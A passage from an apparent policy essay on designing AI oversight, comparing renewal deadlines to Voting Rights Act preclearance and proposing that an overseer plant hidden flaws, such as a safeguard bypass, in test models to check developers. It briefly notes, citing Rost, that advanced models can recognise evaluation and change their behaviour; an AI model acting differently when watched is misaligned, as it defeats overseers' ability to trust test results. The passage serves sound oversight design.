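The deadlines forced Congress to vote, but after 1975 they did not make it reconsider which places needed supervision. The Congressional Research Service's *The Voting Rights Act of 1965* reports that the law that reached the Supreme Court still relied on voting patterns from 1964, 1968 and 1972. An AI law with a similar formula might still use a computing-power threshold from 2026 long after developers could build dangerous models with far less computing power.

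A renewal rule for AI should therefore require recent evidence, and the period should be closer to three years than 25. But a legislature may fail to renew a power simply because it can't agree on anything, and developers could hold back risky releases until the deadline passed. Letting different parts of the power expire separately could reduce these risks. Routine reviews could lapse unless the overseer justified each one with new data, while a narrow emergency power continued.

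### Testing whether developers can manage alone

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop an AI system is only a claim until somebody has used or tested it. They propose that each company test its power to stop its system under independent observation, or admit that it has never done so. Similarly, American nuclear plants already rehearse a major emergency every two years in front of federal inspectors, who also judge whether the plant's own review finds the mistakes.

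An AI overseer could plant flaws in a test model, such as a way around its safeguards, and give no hints while the developer evaluated the model and decided whether to release it. The overseer would record its own answer beforehand so that it couldn't change it later. Someone at the developer would also have to halt a practice launch despite objections from product staff, since finding a flaw is of little use if nobody acts on it.

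Such an exercise needs many hidden flaws to be convincing. A developer that found 10 out of 10 could still miss about a quarter of similar flaws, at the usual 95% confidence level, and would have to find about 30 out of 30 to rule out a miss rate above 10%. Developers would also learn what kinds of flaw the overseer tends to hide, and a rehearsed launch puts no real money at risk.

Real releases would be a better test. The overseer could privately record its view of each one and stay silent unless it saw a danger of severe or irreversible harm. After a year, the overseer and the developer could compare their decisions and discuss the differences, some of which would come from the overseer's mistakes. This still wouldn't test a developer working entirely alone, because its staff would know that somebody was there to catch the worst errors.

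### Permanent authority without permanent involvement

Ten safe releases are weak evidence that a developer's next model will be safe, even if it resembles the first ten. The evidence is weaker still if the model differs from them, and it may have abilities that none of them had. By comparison, a decade of clean elections in a county is decent evidence about the next election, because the county runs much the same elections year after year.

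Rost's *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) compares six arrangements for overseeing AI, from software that helps judges sentence offenders to the voluntary promises of leading developers. The sentencing software is hard to check mainly because its makers keep it secret, so forcing them to disclose it would solve much of the problem. Advanced models can recognise that they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, and full access to the model doesn't solve that. Rost made all the ratings himself, and he concedes that the most capable systems in his sample may simply have the weakest institutions. But if he is right, a clean record should be treated with caution, because it could mean that neither the developer nor the overseer could see the faults.

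That is a good reason to keep the overseer's authority, but a much weaker reason to involve the overseer in every release. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of AI medical devices submit a plan for future changes. If the agency approves the plan, they can make those changes without asking permission each time. An AI developer with a good record and good exercise results could release ordinary updates in the same way, and return to full review when a model showed a new dangerous ability.

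Returning to oversight after leaving it need not be a disgrace. Elmore County, Idaho, left preclearance in 1966 and again in 1984. It had come back under preclearance in between, presumably because Congress widened the formula.

Deciding when a model is new enough to need review is difficult. Since reporting duties can discourage developers from looking for dangerous abilities, the overseer would have to keep testing models itself. It would also need the practice, because AI evaluators who had not examined a leading model for two years would be of little use in an emergency. Moore, by contrast, could close his office in Brčko because another diplomat could pick up the work later.

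If the overseer tests every model, developers may wait for its results before forming their own view. The overseer could prevent this by withholding its findings, unless they were urgent, until the developer had put its decision in writing. This would take developers some time, and they would occasionally have to reverse a decision they had just made.
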